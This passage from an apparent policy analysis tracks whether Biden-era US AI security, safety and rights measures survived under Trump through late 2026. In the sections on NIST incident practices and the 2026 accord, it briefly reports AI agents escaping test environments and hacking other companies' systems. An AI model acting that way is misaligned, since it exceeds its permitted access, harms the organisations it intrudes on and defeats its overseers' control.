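- estimate civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people;
- remove human control over actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

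The framework allowed other "high-impact" uses if agencies took precautions. Examples included identifying people in real time from biometric data alone when this could lead to military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. For these uses, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system, look for unlawful discrimination, train operators and keep humans responsible, much as civilian agencies did under M-24-10. They also had to keep a yearly inventory.

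NSM-25 has a security rationale, since it passes the tests of stated purpose and supporters' arguments. It fails the test of legal authority on a strict reading, because Biden relied on the president's own defence powers rather than a power granted by Congress. The framework on its own is harder to classify, because many of its bans protected civil rights and others, such as the rule on nuclear weapons, were about safety.

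### Why it lasted 16 months

The review of Biden's national security memoranda, due by 6 March 2025, did not lead Trump to revoke NSM-25 that year. In April 2025, Goodman predicted that the memorandum would be revoked next, which happened 13 months later.

The administration never publicly explained the delay, and NSM-25's survival does not mean officials approved of it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the replacement calls NSM-25 an "outdated document" that slowed adoption with "ideological mandates" and encouraged agencies to depend on single suppliers. The complaint about mandates probably refers to the framework's rules on discrimination and the uses it banned. The complaint about suppliers is a poor description of NSM-25, which told agencies to seek more competition among them. In practice, however, the armed forces had come to depend on particular companies, as their dispute with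 Anthropic showed in early 2026.

That dispute, over Anthropic's limits on military use of its models, probably affected the timing and content of the new policy. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight AI companies to use their products on classified networks, and Trump signed the new policy in June. But NSM-25 may also have lasted because, unlike M-24-10, it had no deadline for revision and officials were busy with other things.

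### What NSPM-11 carries on

The replacement, NSPM-11, is the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Its four stated principles are to adopt AI quickly, adapt commercial and open-source products, make sure systems are reliable and controllable, and hold commanders accountable for how people use those systems.

Testing continues, but its focus has changed. Trump told the National Security Agency and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing and verifying the systems that security agencies use. He also asked for plans for a test range where agencies could try AI for national security work. NSPM-11 does not cover testing developers' models before release, which Trump had addressed three days earlier in Executive Order 14409.

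The government still helps frontier developers guard against theft. NSPM-11 orders partnerships with willing companies, in which the government may share intelligence about threats, help vet staff, take part in joint red-team exercises and improve data-centre security. Biden's memorandum had a similar purpose, but NSPM-11 explicitly covers "malicious distillation attacks", which use a model's answers to copy its abilities.

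NSPM-11 directs agencies to use special hiring and pay powers, train their existing staff, and create a reserve of outside experts the government can call on. It contains nothing like Biden's instruction to help skilled foreigners enter the country. Its plans for more computing power and for intelligence on foreign AI also resemble parts of NSM-25.

### What it ends

Section 3(f) of NSPM-11 "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". The framework was the main guidance associated with NSM-25, so its bans and minimum practices appear to have ended on the same day.

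NSPM-11 bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and requires them to respect the Constitution and privacy law. Most of these limits restate duties that agencies already had. Some of the framework's bans did too, but others went further. For example, using an unreliable model to estimate how many civilians an attack would kill is not obviously illegal, but the framework forbade agencies to use a model for this unless it had been rigorously tested and was overseen by trained people. NSPM-11 contains only a general requirement to test systems and keep them under control.

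NSPM-11 also omits the aim of building international rules for AI. The memorandum mentions allies only in connection with sharing intelligence about foreign AI and responding to the threats it poses.

The AI Safety Institute, by then renamed CAISI, also lost its role in presidential national security policy. NSM-11 does not mention CAISI or its parent agency, NIST, and is not addressed to the Commerce Department. CAISI continued to test models under its agreements with companies, but a presidential memorandum no longer named it as the companies' main contact. The security rationale in NSM-25 therefore did little to protect the institute in the long term.

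### New rules for suppliers

The most important additions concern AI suppliers. Under NSPM-11, agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that the armed forces depend on, degrade it, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

The rule applies to what a company is able to do, even if it has never done it. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can normally switch off a customer's access or release a new version at any time. To satisfy the rule, a supplier might have to install a fixed copy of the model on a government network, or accept contract terms that forbid both actions. It is less clear whether the rule covers a model that refuses certain requests because of its training. If the refusals were present when the government accepted the model, the company has not changed anything, but officials could still argue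 that it has prevented some uses.

As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. The requirement also covers work that such a company does as a supplier to another contractor. An agency can grant an exception for up to a year if national security requires it, but must report the exception to two of the president's advisers within 30 days.

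There is a good argument for the first rule. Soldiers could die if a system stopped working during an operation, and an elected government has a stronger claim than a company to decide how the country fights. But suppliers' terms had also been an outside check on how the armed forces used AI, and Trump weakened that check in the same document that ended the framework's bans. The contract rule adds to the pressure on suppliers. The policies it refers to are so broad that a company can't easily know which conduct would count as a pattern, and it may give up reasonable restrictions to be safe.

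### Civilian rules as a model for the military

Trump still intended security agencies to have some rules on risk. NSPM-11 ordered a new policy for AI in national security systems by 3 September 2026, to replace part of an earlier security measure. It said the policy should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian systems, and named as an example M-25-21, which had replaced a rights and safety measure.

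Following M-25-21 would restore some of the framework's requirements, including impact assessments, testing before use and human oversight. It would not restore the bans, because M-25-21 doesn't prohibit any particular use of AI. Several of its safeguards would also be hard to apply to secret work, since an intelligence agency is unlikely to publish its waivers or offer an appeal to people it has under surveillance.

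The Pentagon also had to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, by 3 September and review it every year after that. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argued in July that people could not agree on what counts as an autonomous weapon, and that the Pentagon should update its existing definitions rather than start again. A classified annex to NSPM-11 was also due on 3 September. The standard testing methods and a joint strategy on managing AI risks were due by 3 October.

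It is unclear whether officials met these deadlines. There appears to be no public report of a new directive or governance policy by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that none was issued, because the government may keep such documents secret. But the Pentagon published the 2012 and 2023 versions of Directive 3000.09, and a new version would probably have attracted attention.

NSM-25 counts as "kept" at the end of 2025. By December 2026, its provisions on testing the government's own systems, protecting developers and recruiting talent count as "replaced by a near equivalent". The framework's bans count as "withdrawn". Its minimum practices do too, unless the policy due in September has taken effect without public notice.

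## Voluntary guidance on safety, discrimination and workers' rights

The Biden administration also advised private companies on developing and using AI, mostly without creating new legal duties. This guidance covered model safety, discrimination and workers' rights. In 2025, agencies removed most of the guidance on discrimination and workers' rights. The safety guidance mostly stayed in place, although the White House told NIST to edit its best-known document.

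### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP, the White House science office, published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, a year before Executive Order 14110. The Blueprint lists five protections people should have: safe and effective systems, freedom from discrimination by algorithms, privacy, an explanation when AI affects them, and the option of dealing with a human instead.

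The Blueprint was a white paper with no legal force, and OSTP said it was not official government policy. M-24-10 made some of the Blueprint's ideas mandatory for federal agencies, including notice of harmful decisions and opt-outs. OMB dropped those two requirements in April 2025.

The Blueprint disappeared from the White House website on 20 January 2025 along with the rest of Biden's pages, but the National Archives keeps a copy. The Trump administration appears never to have formally withdrawn it, and did not need to because it was not binding. "Suspended" is the closest label for its status at both dates.

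### Discrimination in hiring

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal laws against discrimination at work. An employer can violate one of these laws, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, without intending to discriminate if its way of choosing staff excludes one group much more than another and it can't show that the job requires that method. Lawyers call this "disparate impact". AI can easily cause it because a model trained on past hiring decisions may reproduce their patterns without anyone intending it.

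In May 2023 the EEOC explained how employers could check for disparate impact. Suppose 80 white and 40 Black applicants take a test that an algorithm scores, and 48 white and 12 Black applicants pass. The pass rates are 60% and 30%, so Black applicants pass at half the rate of white applicants. Under a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below 80% is a sign of disparate impact. The EEOC warned that employers could be responsible even if another company had designed the software.

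An earlier EEOC document from May 2022 covered the Americans with Disabilities Act. The agency warned, for example, that software analysing speech in video interviews might reject someone with a speech impediment who could do the job well.

The EEOC removed its AI guidance from its website on 27 January 2025, according to K&L Gates' *The Changing Landscape of AI* (2025). Four days earlier, Trump had ordered a review of actions taken under Biden's Executive Order 14110. Both guidance documents were older than Executive Order 14110, so the review did not require the EEOC to remove them. Cooley's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2025) notes that the agency also had a new acting chair, Andrea Lucas. One page on AI and disability remained online, but the National Law Review found little on it except broken links and a video.

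### Guidance for employers and landlords

In section 6 of Executive Order 14110, Biden told the Labor Department to write principles for employers who use AI. The department published them in May 2024 and added detailed best practices that October. It advised employers to tell workers and their unions about AI systems, check the systems for discrimination, keep humans involved in important decisions about staff, collect no more data on workers than necessary, and retrain people whose jobs AI changed. Employers did not have to follow this advice unless another law required it.

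The department supported a separate framework on hiring disabled people, which appeared in September 2024. K&L Gates reported that the department first marked both publications as possibly out of date. Cullen (2025) reported in *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* on 28 January 2025 that the department had taken down guidance on AI and discrimination. In March 2026, Langevin confirmed that the department's guidance on avoiding discrimination in hiring was no longer on government websites.

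The Department of Housing and Urban Development issued two guidance documents in spring 2024, also in response to Biden's order, on how the Fair Housing Act applies to tenant-screening software and to systems that choose who sees housing advertisements online. For instance, a screening score based on old eviction records might disproportionately exclude one racial group and be a poor predictor of who would pay the rent. The department appears to have withdrawn both documents in September 2025, along with other fair housing guidance.

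### What removing the guidance changed

The civil rights laws still apply to AI. Pauline Kim, a law professor, told TechTarget that the EEOC's guidance had only tried to help employers understand how existing Title VII doctrines applied to the new tools. In *AI and Workplace Discrimination*, the law firm Husch Blackwell describes the removals as an effective rescission of the guidance but tells employers that their obligations are the same. An employer whose software fails the four-fifths check is still subject to the same statute, but has less official guidance on how it applies.

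Changes in enforcement mattered more. In April 2025, Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules in every field, not only AI. On 15 September, the EEOC sent its field offices a memorandum about such cases. According to Workforce Bulletin's *The EEOC’s Shift Away from Disparate Impact Liability*, the agency planned to close all pending disparate impact charges by the end of that month and give complainants letters allowing them to sue. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) adds that the EEOC eliminated the jobs of many of its statisticians and labour economists, whose analysis it needs to prove unintentional discrimination by hiring software.

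A private lawsuit is a poor substitute in these cases. A rejected applicant usually can't see how the software scored other people, and may not know that an employer used it. The EEOC can demand an employer's records during an investigation, but an individual generally has to sue first. In May 2025, a federal judge in California did let Derek Mobley pursue age discrimination claims against Workday, a maker of hiring software, on behalf of applicants across the country. But few applicants have the money or evidence to bring a case like that.

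The law remains in force, but the federal government does much less to enforce the part most relevant to AI. The EEOC still enforces the ban on intentional discrimination.

### The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's voluntary AI framework, released in January 2023, helps organisations in any industry find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. More than 240 organisations contributed to it over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, passed during Trump's first term, required NIST to write the framework, which therefore did not depend on Executive Order 14110.

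NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) divides AI risk management into four functions. An organisation "governs" by assigning responsibility for risk, "maps" where a system could cause harm, "measures" those risks, and "manages" the most important ones. The framework also lists the qualities of trustworthy AI. Most are technical, such as reliability, safety and security, but one is fairness, "with harmful biases managed".

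In July 2024, NIST added a profile for generative AI, which Biden had requested in Executive Order 14110. The profile describes 12 risks, including false statements, help with weapons, biased output, misleading content and environmental damage, and suggests just over 200 actions. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, substantially complying with the latest version of the profile can help a company defend itself if it is accused of misusing AI.

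#### The instruction to edit it

In the AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. According to an opinion piece for CEPA, a policy institute, Trump's wider campaign against what he called "woke AI" included an order requiring agencies to use only ideologically neutral language models.

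The instruction's effect depends on how broadly NIST interprets it. The framework recommends prioritising diversity and inclusion in the workforce that manages AI risks, and NIST could delete this recommendation without changing how anyone tests a model. But if NIST treated all measurement of bias as a diversity policy, it would have to remove one of the qualities the framework lists for trustworthy AI. Misleading content and environmental damage feature more prominently in the generative AI profile than in the original framework, though NIST's summary of the instruction mentions only the original framework.

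NIST appears not to have published a revised framework by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the instruction. NIST says on its website that it is revising the framework, and still offers the 2023 text there. It also still lists the generative AI profile, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for a new profile on critical infrastructure, with "Trustworthy AI" in its title. The framework and the generative AI profile therefore count as "kept" at both dates, but the framework's label could change once NIST finishes the revision.

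### Draft guidance on dangerous models

The AI Safety Institute also wrote guidance on preventing misuse of dual-use foundation models. It released a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025, days before Biden left office. It advised developers to estimate a model's dangerous capabilities before training it, protect the weights from theft, test the model, and release it only once they had reduced the risk of misuse to an acceptable level. The second draft gave more attention to open models and to chemical, biological and cyber threats.

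The rationale for this guidance is mixed. NIST has no special defence powers, and supporters largely saw the work as AI safety, but the guidance's stated purpose was to prevent deliberate harm, including weapons development and cyberattacks. Comments on the second draft closed in March 2025. No final version appears to have followed, so the guidance counts as "never finished" at both dates.

NIST returned to a related problem in 2026, after AI agents broke out of test environments and entered other organisations' systems. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends ten voluntary practices for developers, including monitoring agents, shutting down undesired activity and notifying the government. The document uses "super intelligence" because Trump had ordered agencies on 29 September to stop writing "artificial intelligence". Dickey says in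 *AI by any other name?* that this did not change existing legal definitions.

The October practices cover agents that do things nobody told them to do. Their definition of an incident excludes actions that an attacker directed, so they do not replace the draft on misuse. Uninstructed actions by agents are a safety problem, but the three agencies published the practices as cybersecurity guidance.

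### The company commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- test models before release, with help from outside experts;
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
- protect unreleased model weights;
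- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- develop ways to identify AI-generated content;
- publish what their models can and can't do;
- research risks to society, including bias and threats to privacy;
- use AI to help with problems such as disease and climate change.

The government could not enforce these promises. Reporters O'Brien and Miller pointed out at the time that the companies had agreed to some outside oversight but had not said who would audit them. The White House didn't set up a way to monitor compliance either.

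*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 indicators, based on public evidence that they had met their commitments by the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 83% for OpenAI to 13% for Apple. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

These scores probably understate compliance, because companies have good reason not to publish how they protect their model weights. Some barely develop models of their own, so the promise to protect weights hardly applied to them. But the study shows how little anyone could verify while Biden was still in office.

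Wang and colleagues note that Trump did not cancel the commitments when he revoked Executive Order 14110. But in March 2025, a watchdog group noticed that Anthropic had deleted them from its website, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company still intended to honour them.

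By July 2026, Anthropic was linking its testing and security practices to later international agreements, such as the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and said the voluntary frameworks overlapped considerably. A company can therefore have other reasons to keep doing what it promised in 2023, including California's law on frontier models, which Anthropic also cites.

#### The accord of September 2026

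On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed a two-page voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently reported that their agents had hacked other companies' systems. In a poll that month, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

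The terms, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes them, compare with the 2023 commitments as follows:

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 by July 2024 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
| Checks on models | Internal and outside testing before release | Internal controls on capabilities and alignment, during training and after release |
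| Who checks the company | No named auditor | A second internal team, an independent auditor or evaluator, and a board committee |
| Bias, privacy and labelling of AI content | Included | Not among the required controls |
| Legal force | None | None; Trump called it "morally binding" |

The accord is more specific about audits than the 2023 commitments, but covers fewer companies and subjects. Of its six signatories, all but xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Amazon and Microsoft, among the first to sign in 2023, did not sign the accord. The older commitments count as "kept" at both dates because nobody ended them, though by late 2026 the White House was promoting the accord instead.

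### Rights guidance did worse

| Guidance | Main concern | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights | Rights | Suspended | Suspended |
| EEOC guidance on AI in hiring | Rights | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| Labor Department guidance for employers | Workers' rights | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| Housing guidance | Rights | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Safety, with some rights content | Kept | Kept, with edits to the framework pending |
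| Draft guidance on misuse of models | Safety and security | Never finished | Never finished |
| Company commitments of 2023 | Safety, with some rights content | Kept | Kept |

All the guidance was voluntary, so legal form can't explain this difference. The instruction to NIST is the clearest evidence because it concerns a single document with one author and one audience. The White House left the framework's approach to safety alone but objected to its material on diversity, misinformation and climate change. Whitford (2025), in *On AI security risks, US plan shows overlap between Trump, Biden*, found continuity in how the same Action Plan approached studying and testing advanced models.

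The cost to companies is a more plausible rival explanation, because the EEOC's guidance described how employers might break the law, while NIST offered optional methods. But employers saved little when the guidance disappeared. The experts Cullen interviewed advised them not to change their plans, since applicants could still sue.

The administration's opposition to diversity programmes and disparate impact claims explains more of what happened to the rights guidance. That opposition also affected schools, lenders and government contractors, so the guidance would probably have been at risk even if Trump had liked the rest of Biden's AI policy. Safety guidance faced no comparable campaign. Work on it also slowed in 2025, when the draft on misuse stalled, but the hacking incidents of 2026 gave the White House a reason to return to the subject.

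## Whether the security rationale predicted survival

Many observers expected Trump to drop Biden's safety rules and keep or strengthen his security rules. A Carnegie Endowment essay from December 2024 mentioned analysts who expected lighter regulation, stronger export controls and more military use of AI. Early in 2025, the law firm Steptoe advised clients not to mistake the administration's dislike of "AI safety" for a general retreat from regulation. It predicted any changes to the security rules would mostly strengthen them.

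These forecasts were only partly right. Among fifteen Biden measures, those with a security rationale were no more likely than the rest to survive in function until December 2026. Other features of the measures explain the outcomes better.

### The argument and its premises

The case for the security rationale has two premises:

1. Measures with a security rationale had support from both parties.
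2. The new administration kept measures that had such support.

The first premise fits the controls aimed at China. Steptoe notes that members of both parties called for tighter chip controls after advances by Chinese AI companies, and Congress wrote the investment limits into statute in December 2025. The AI Diffusion Rule was more contentious, and both sides appealed to security. The Biden White House defended the rule in a fact sheet, quoted by the law firm Mintz (2025), as a way to ensure that "the world's AI runs on American rails". Trump's officials had much the same aim, but abandoned the rule because they thought it would drive customers to Chinese suppliers.

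The second premise is weaker. Trump licensed chip sales to China in return for a share of the revenue, although the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House committee on China criticised the payments. He also did not always see a threat where Congress did. When a reporter asked whether the Chinese developer DeepSeek endangered national security, Trump called its model "a very good development". The Internet Governance Project, a university research group, quoted this in February 2025 and asked whether he would curb Congress's habit of putting security before commerce.

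Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would also require that measures without a security rationale lacked bipartisan support. The AI Safety Institute is a clear counterexample. According to ARI, Republicans and Democrats had both sponsored bills to authorise and fund it, and more than 45 organisations had backed the idea, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. The Washington Examiner's *Feds’ approach to AI could change significantly in the next Trump administration* describes a similar appeal to Congress, in which large AI companies argued that the institute gave the United States an advantage over other countries.

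### Two more cases

#### The order on AI data centres

Biden signed Executive Order 14141 six days before he left office. WilmerHale's *Assessing Throughlines in the Trump Administration’s AI Regulatory Approach* (2025) summarises the order's main instructions. The Defense and Energy departments each had to find at least three federal sites that companies could lease for frontier AI data centres and new clean power plants to supply them, and agencies had to speed up permits. The departments had until 28 February 2025 to list the sites, but neither had done so publicly by early April.

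The order's rationale is mixed. It passes the test of stated purpose because Biden put national security first among his reasons. It fails the other two tests because he relied on ordinary powers over federal land and supporters mostly talked about energy, jobs and economic competition.

Trump left the order in place for six months, then revoked it on 23 July 2025 in section 4 of Executive Order 14318 (Federal Register, 2025). Like Biden's order, the new one offers federal land and faster permits, and it adds possible loans, grants and tax incentives. It drops the preference for clean power and favours gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants. Biden's order therefore counts as "replaced by a near equivalent" at both dates, while its clean power provisions count as "withdrawn".

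#### The national research computing pilot

Academic researchers can rarely afford the computing power that AI companies use. In Executive Order 14110, Biden told the National Science Foundation (NSF) to start a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers computing time, data and models. The pilot opened in January 2024 with help from 14 other agencies and 28 private partners, according to NSF. The pilot meets none of the three tests for a security rationale, because its purpose was to widen access to research.

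When Trump revoked the order, ARI expected staff to continue existing projects but perhaps take on no new ones. According to Government Executive (2026), the pilot was due to end in January 2026, so the administration could have let it expire. Instead, the AI Action Plan recommended a small permanent organisation to run it. In September 2026, NSF chose a team led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026) to do this, with $35 million over five years. That is $7 million a year, enough to coordinate the resource but far too little to buy a frontier computing cluster. By then the pilot had supported more than 800 projects, by NSF's count. It counts as "kept" at both dates.

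### The fifteen cases

The table leaves out Executive Order 14110 itself, because the measures made under it are listed separately. It also leaves out M-24-18, which OMB replaced on the same day as M-24-10, and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was never official policy. "Cost" is a rough judgement of how much a measure reduced American companies' sales or added to their work.

| Measure | Rationale | Legal form | Cost to US companies | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
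|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Security | BIS rules | High | Kept but tightened | Kept; looser for sales to China, tighter for data centres elsewhere |
| Investment limits | Security | Final rule | Low | Kept | Kept |
| AI Diffusion Rule | Security | Interim final rule | High | Suspended | Withdrawn, except two provisions |
| Cloud customer rule | Security | Proposed rule | Moderate | Never finished | Never finished |
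| NSM-25 | Security | Presidential memorandum | Low | Kept | Replaced by a near equivalent; bans withdrawn |
| DNA synthesis screening | Security | Condition on grants | Low | Suspended | Replaced by a near equivalent |
| Developer reporting | Mixed | Proposed rule | Low | Never finished | Never finished |
| Draft guidance on misuse | Mixed | Draft voluntary guidance | None | Never finished | Never finished |
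| Data centre order | Mixed | Executive order | None | Replaced by a near equivalent | Replaced by a near equivalent |
| AI Safety Institute | Safety | Office | Low | Kept but loosened | Kept but tightened |
| M-24-10 | Rights and safety | Guidance to agencies | Low | Replaced by a near equivalent | Replaced by a near equivalent |
| NIST framework and generative AI profile | Safety | Voluntary guidance | None | Kept | Kept |
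| Company commitments | Safety | Voluntary agreement | Low | Kept | Kept |
| Guidance for employers and landlords | Rights | Agency guidance | Low | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| Research computing pilot | Research | Programme | None | Kept | Kept |

The survivors in each group are:

| Type of survival and date | Security | Mixed | Safety, rights or other | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, end of 2025 | 5 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 6 | 9 of 15 |
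| Formal, December 2026 | 2 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 15 |
| Functional, end of 2025 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 6 | 9 of 15 |
| Functional, December 2026 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 6 | 10 of 15 |

Only the first row clearly supports the claim. At the end of 2025, 83% of the security measures (5 of 6) were still formally in force, compared with 44% of the others (4 of 9). But the government had stopped applying two of the five security measures, the Diffusion Rule and the DNA screening framework. By December 2026, formal survival had dropped to 33% (2 of 6) for the security measures and was 44% for the others. Functional survival was 67% for both groups (4 of 6 and 6 of 9).

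The early lead may reflect the order in which officials worked, since M-24-10 had an early deadline for revision and NSM-25 had none.

### How far the answer moves

Several classifications are open to dispute, so the count needs repeating with those cases reclassified. All figures below are for functional survival in December 2026.

The reclassification that most helps the claim moves the AI Safety Institute and the data centre order into the security group. The institute had taken on national security work in late 2024, and Biden's order on data centres did put security first. Both measures survived:

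- Security: (4 + 2) ÷ (6 + 2) = 6 of 8, or 75%
- Others: (6 − 2) ÷ (9 − 2) = 4 of 7, or 57%

The security group then leads by 18 percentage points. The least favourable reclassification moves developer reporting and the draft on misuse into the security group, because one relied on a defence law and the other covered weapons and cyberattacks. It moves DNA screening out, since that framework came from an order on safe AI. The results become:

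- Security: (4 + 2 − 1) would be wrong here, because neither new member survived, so the sum is (4 − 1) ÷ (6 + 2 − 1) = 3 of 7, or 43%
- Others: (6 + 1) ÷ (9 − 2 + 1) = 7 of 8, or 88%

The security group now trails by 45 points.

The result also depends on how the cases are divided. Counting the employment, labour and housing guidance as three measures instead of one would lower the others to 6 of 11, or 55%, and give the security group a 12-point lead. But if the H200 sales are judged to have ended the chip controls' function, the security group falls to 3 of 6, or 50%, and trails by 17 points. Across all these counts, the gap ranges from 18 points in the claim's favour to 45 against it, so the data do not support a confident conclusion either way.

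Within the combined safety and rights group, the safety measures fared better. All three measures with a mainly safety rationale survived. The guidance for employers and landlords did not, and M-24-10 lost its checks for discrimination but kept its tests of whether a system works.

### Rival explanations

Five other features can be counted in the same way, again using functional survival in December 2026:

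| Feature | Survivors with it | Survivors without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security rationale | 4 of 6 (67%) | 6 of 9 (67%) | 0 points |
| Finished before 20 January 2025 | 10 of 12 (83%) | 0 of 3 (0%) | +83 |
| Congress had ordered, funded or planned for it by then | 4 of 4 (100%) | 6 of 11 (55%) | +45 |
| Low or no cost to US companies | 9 of 12 (75%) | 1 of 3 (33%) | +42 |
| Origins before the Biden administration | 5 of 6 (83%) | 5 of 9 (56%) | +28 |
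| Target abroad | 2 of 4 (50%) | 8 of 11 (73%) | −23 |

#### Completion and legal form

None of the three unfinished measures survived, whatever their rationale. This is partly by definition, since a proposed rule has no effect to preserve. But the new administration could have finished any of them, as it did with the missing verification system for DNA screening. Among the twelve finished measures, a security rationale made little difference. Four of the five security measures survived (80%), as did six of the seven others (86%).

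A measure's legal form explains how it survived better than it explains whether it survived. Officials could end six of the finished measures by issuing or withdrawing a document: NSM-25, the DNA framework, the data centre order, M-24-10, the NIST guidance and the guidance for employers and landlords. By December 2026 only the NIST guidance was still formally in force, but the functions of five of the six continued. The binding rules fared no better, since BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule as easily as a president revokes an order.

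#### Cost to American companies

The two security measures that failed would both have burdened many American companies. A Biden-era rule on firearms exports fits the same pattern. BIS rescinded it in September 2025 after manufacturers complained of losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in sales, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Reverses Biden-Era Firearms Export Control Rule* (2025). Like the Diffusion Rule, it was an interim final rule issued by BIS.

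Even when BIS tightened the chip controls in November 2026, it exempted American-headquartered buyers in the five newly restricted countries. *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, an investment newsletter by Gayed (2026), describes this as a carve-out for the large American cloud companies.

Cost does not fully explain which measures survived. The chip controls survived despite being expensive for Nvidia, and developer reporting was dropped even though it was cheap. The result also depends on classifying the investment limits as low-cost. If they are counted as costly, 2 of 4 costly measures survived (50%), compared with 8 of the other 11 (73%), and the difference shrinks to 23 percentage points.

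#### A target abroad

Measures aimed at foreigners did worse overall than domestic ones, but the two that mainly target China, the chip controls and the investment limits, both lasted. The Diffusion Rule and the cloud customer rule failed, and both would also have affected customers in friendly countries. Targeting China may therefore predict survival better than a security justification does, which fits Steptoe's forecast that the rules on China in particular would grow stronger. But with only two cases on each side, almost any distinction drawn afterwards could fit as well.

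#### Partisan labels

Political branding explains many of the name changes. A president gains by putting his own name on a popular policy and loses little by keeping its substance. ARI predicted in January 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would at least get a new name, and it did. Trump replaced the data centre order even though he wanted the same data centres.

The administration's objection to equity programmes had more effect on substance. *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) compares the rules for government AI under Trump's first administration, Biden and Trump's second. It finds agreement on regulating high-impact systems, on reporting structures and on disclosing how agencies use AI. The disagreements concern equity protections and notices to individuals, which OMB removed from M-24-10. The objection to equity programmes explains the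 loss of rights measures better than cost or legal form does, but it does not explain what happened to the Diffusion Rule.

#### Support in Congress

Before 2025, Congress had funded the AI Safety Institute, required the NIST framework and guidance on agencies' use of AI, and ordered a plan for the research computing resource. All four survived, and none has a security rationale. The investment limits also survived, but they are not a fifth case because Congress wrote them into statute only after Trump had kept them for most of a year.

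Congress's support probably helped by providing money and legal duties that outlasted Executive Order 14110. It may also reflect other factors, such as backing from industry. In their comments on the AI Action Plan in early 2025, some companies asked the administration to preserve the institute, and others wanted it to become a "front door" to the government, according to WilmerHale.

#### Origins before Biden

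Trump had less reason to reject policies that his first administration had started. In May 2024, the think tank FPRI found substantial overlap between the two presidents' AI policies and noted that Biden had often expanded Trump's measures. Siddiqui and colleagues date the semiconductor controls to 2020, under Trump, and count four expansions under Biden. DNA screening, the NIST framework, the research computing resource and the rules for agencies' own AI also have roots before 2021.

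The exception is the cloud customer rule, which Trump had ordered. "Origins" is also a loose criterion, because most policies have some precedent. The EEOC withdrew its guidance on hiring software even though that guidance applied a rule of thumb from 1978.

These explanations overlap, and fifteen cases are too few to separate their effects. For example, the four measures with early support in Congress were all finished and cost companies little, and three of them had origins before the Biden administration.

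### How long executive orders usually last

In an essay on NSM-25 for the Institute for Law & AI, Shaw observes that national security policy has traditionally changed relatively little between administrations, which is a reason to expect continuity that does not depend on party support. Research on executive orders allows a rough test of that expectation, though it does not cover agency rules or voluntary agreements.

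Thrower's *To Revoke or Not Revoke* (2017) uses survival analysis, a statistical method for estimating how long something lasts, to study orders revoked between 1937 and 2013. It finds that an order's lifespan depends on its own fixed features and on later changes in the political climate. A follow-up manuscript, *Between Two Fires*, reports that presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013, and revoked 31%. *Executive Action that Lasts*, by Lowande and Poznansky, counts roughly 1,600 revocations among about 6,500 orders since 1937, or 25%.

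Most orders therefore stay in force for decades, and the chance of revocation during the next presidential term is about 11%. Trump revoked both of Biden's main AI orders within about six months of taking office. But the historical rate probably understates the risk to any Biden order, because Trump revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda on his first day in 2025, whereas *Between Two Fires* counts 11 Obama orders that he revoked on taking office in 2017.

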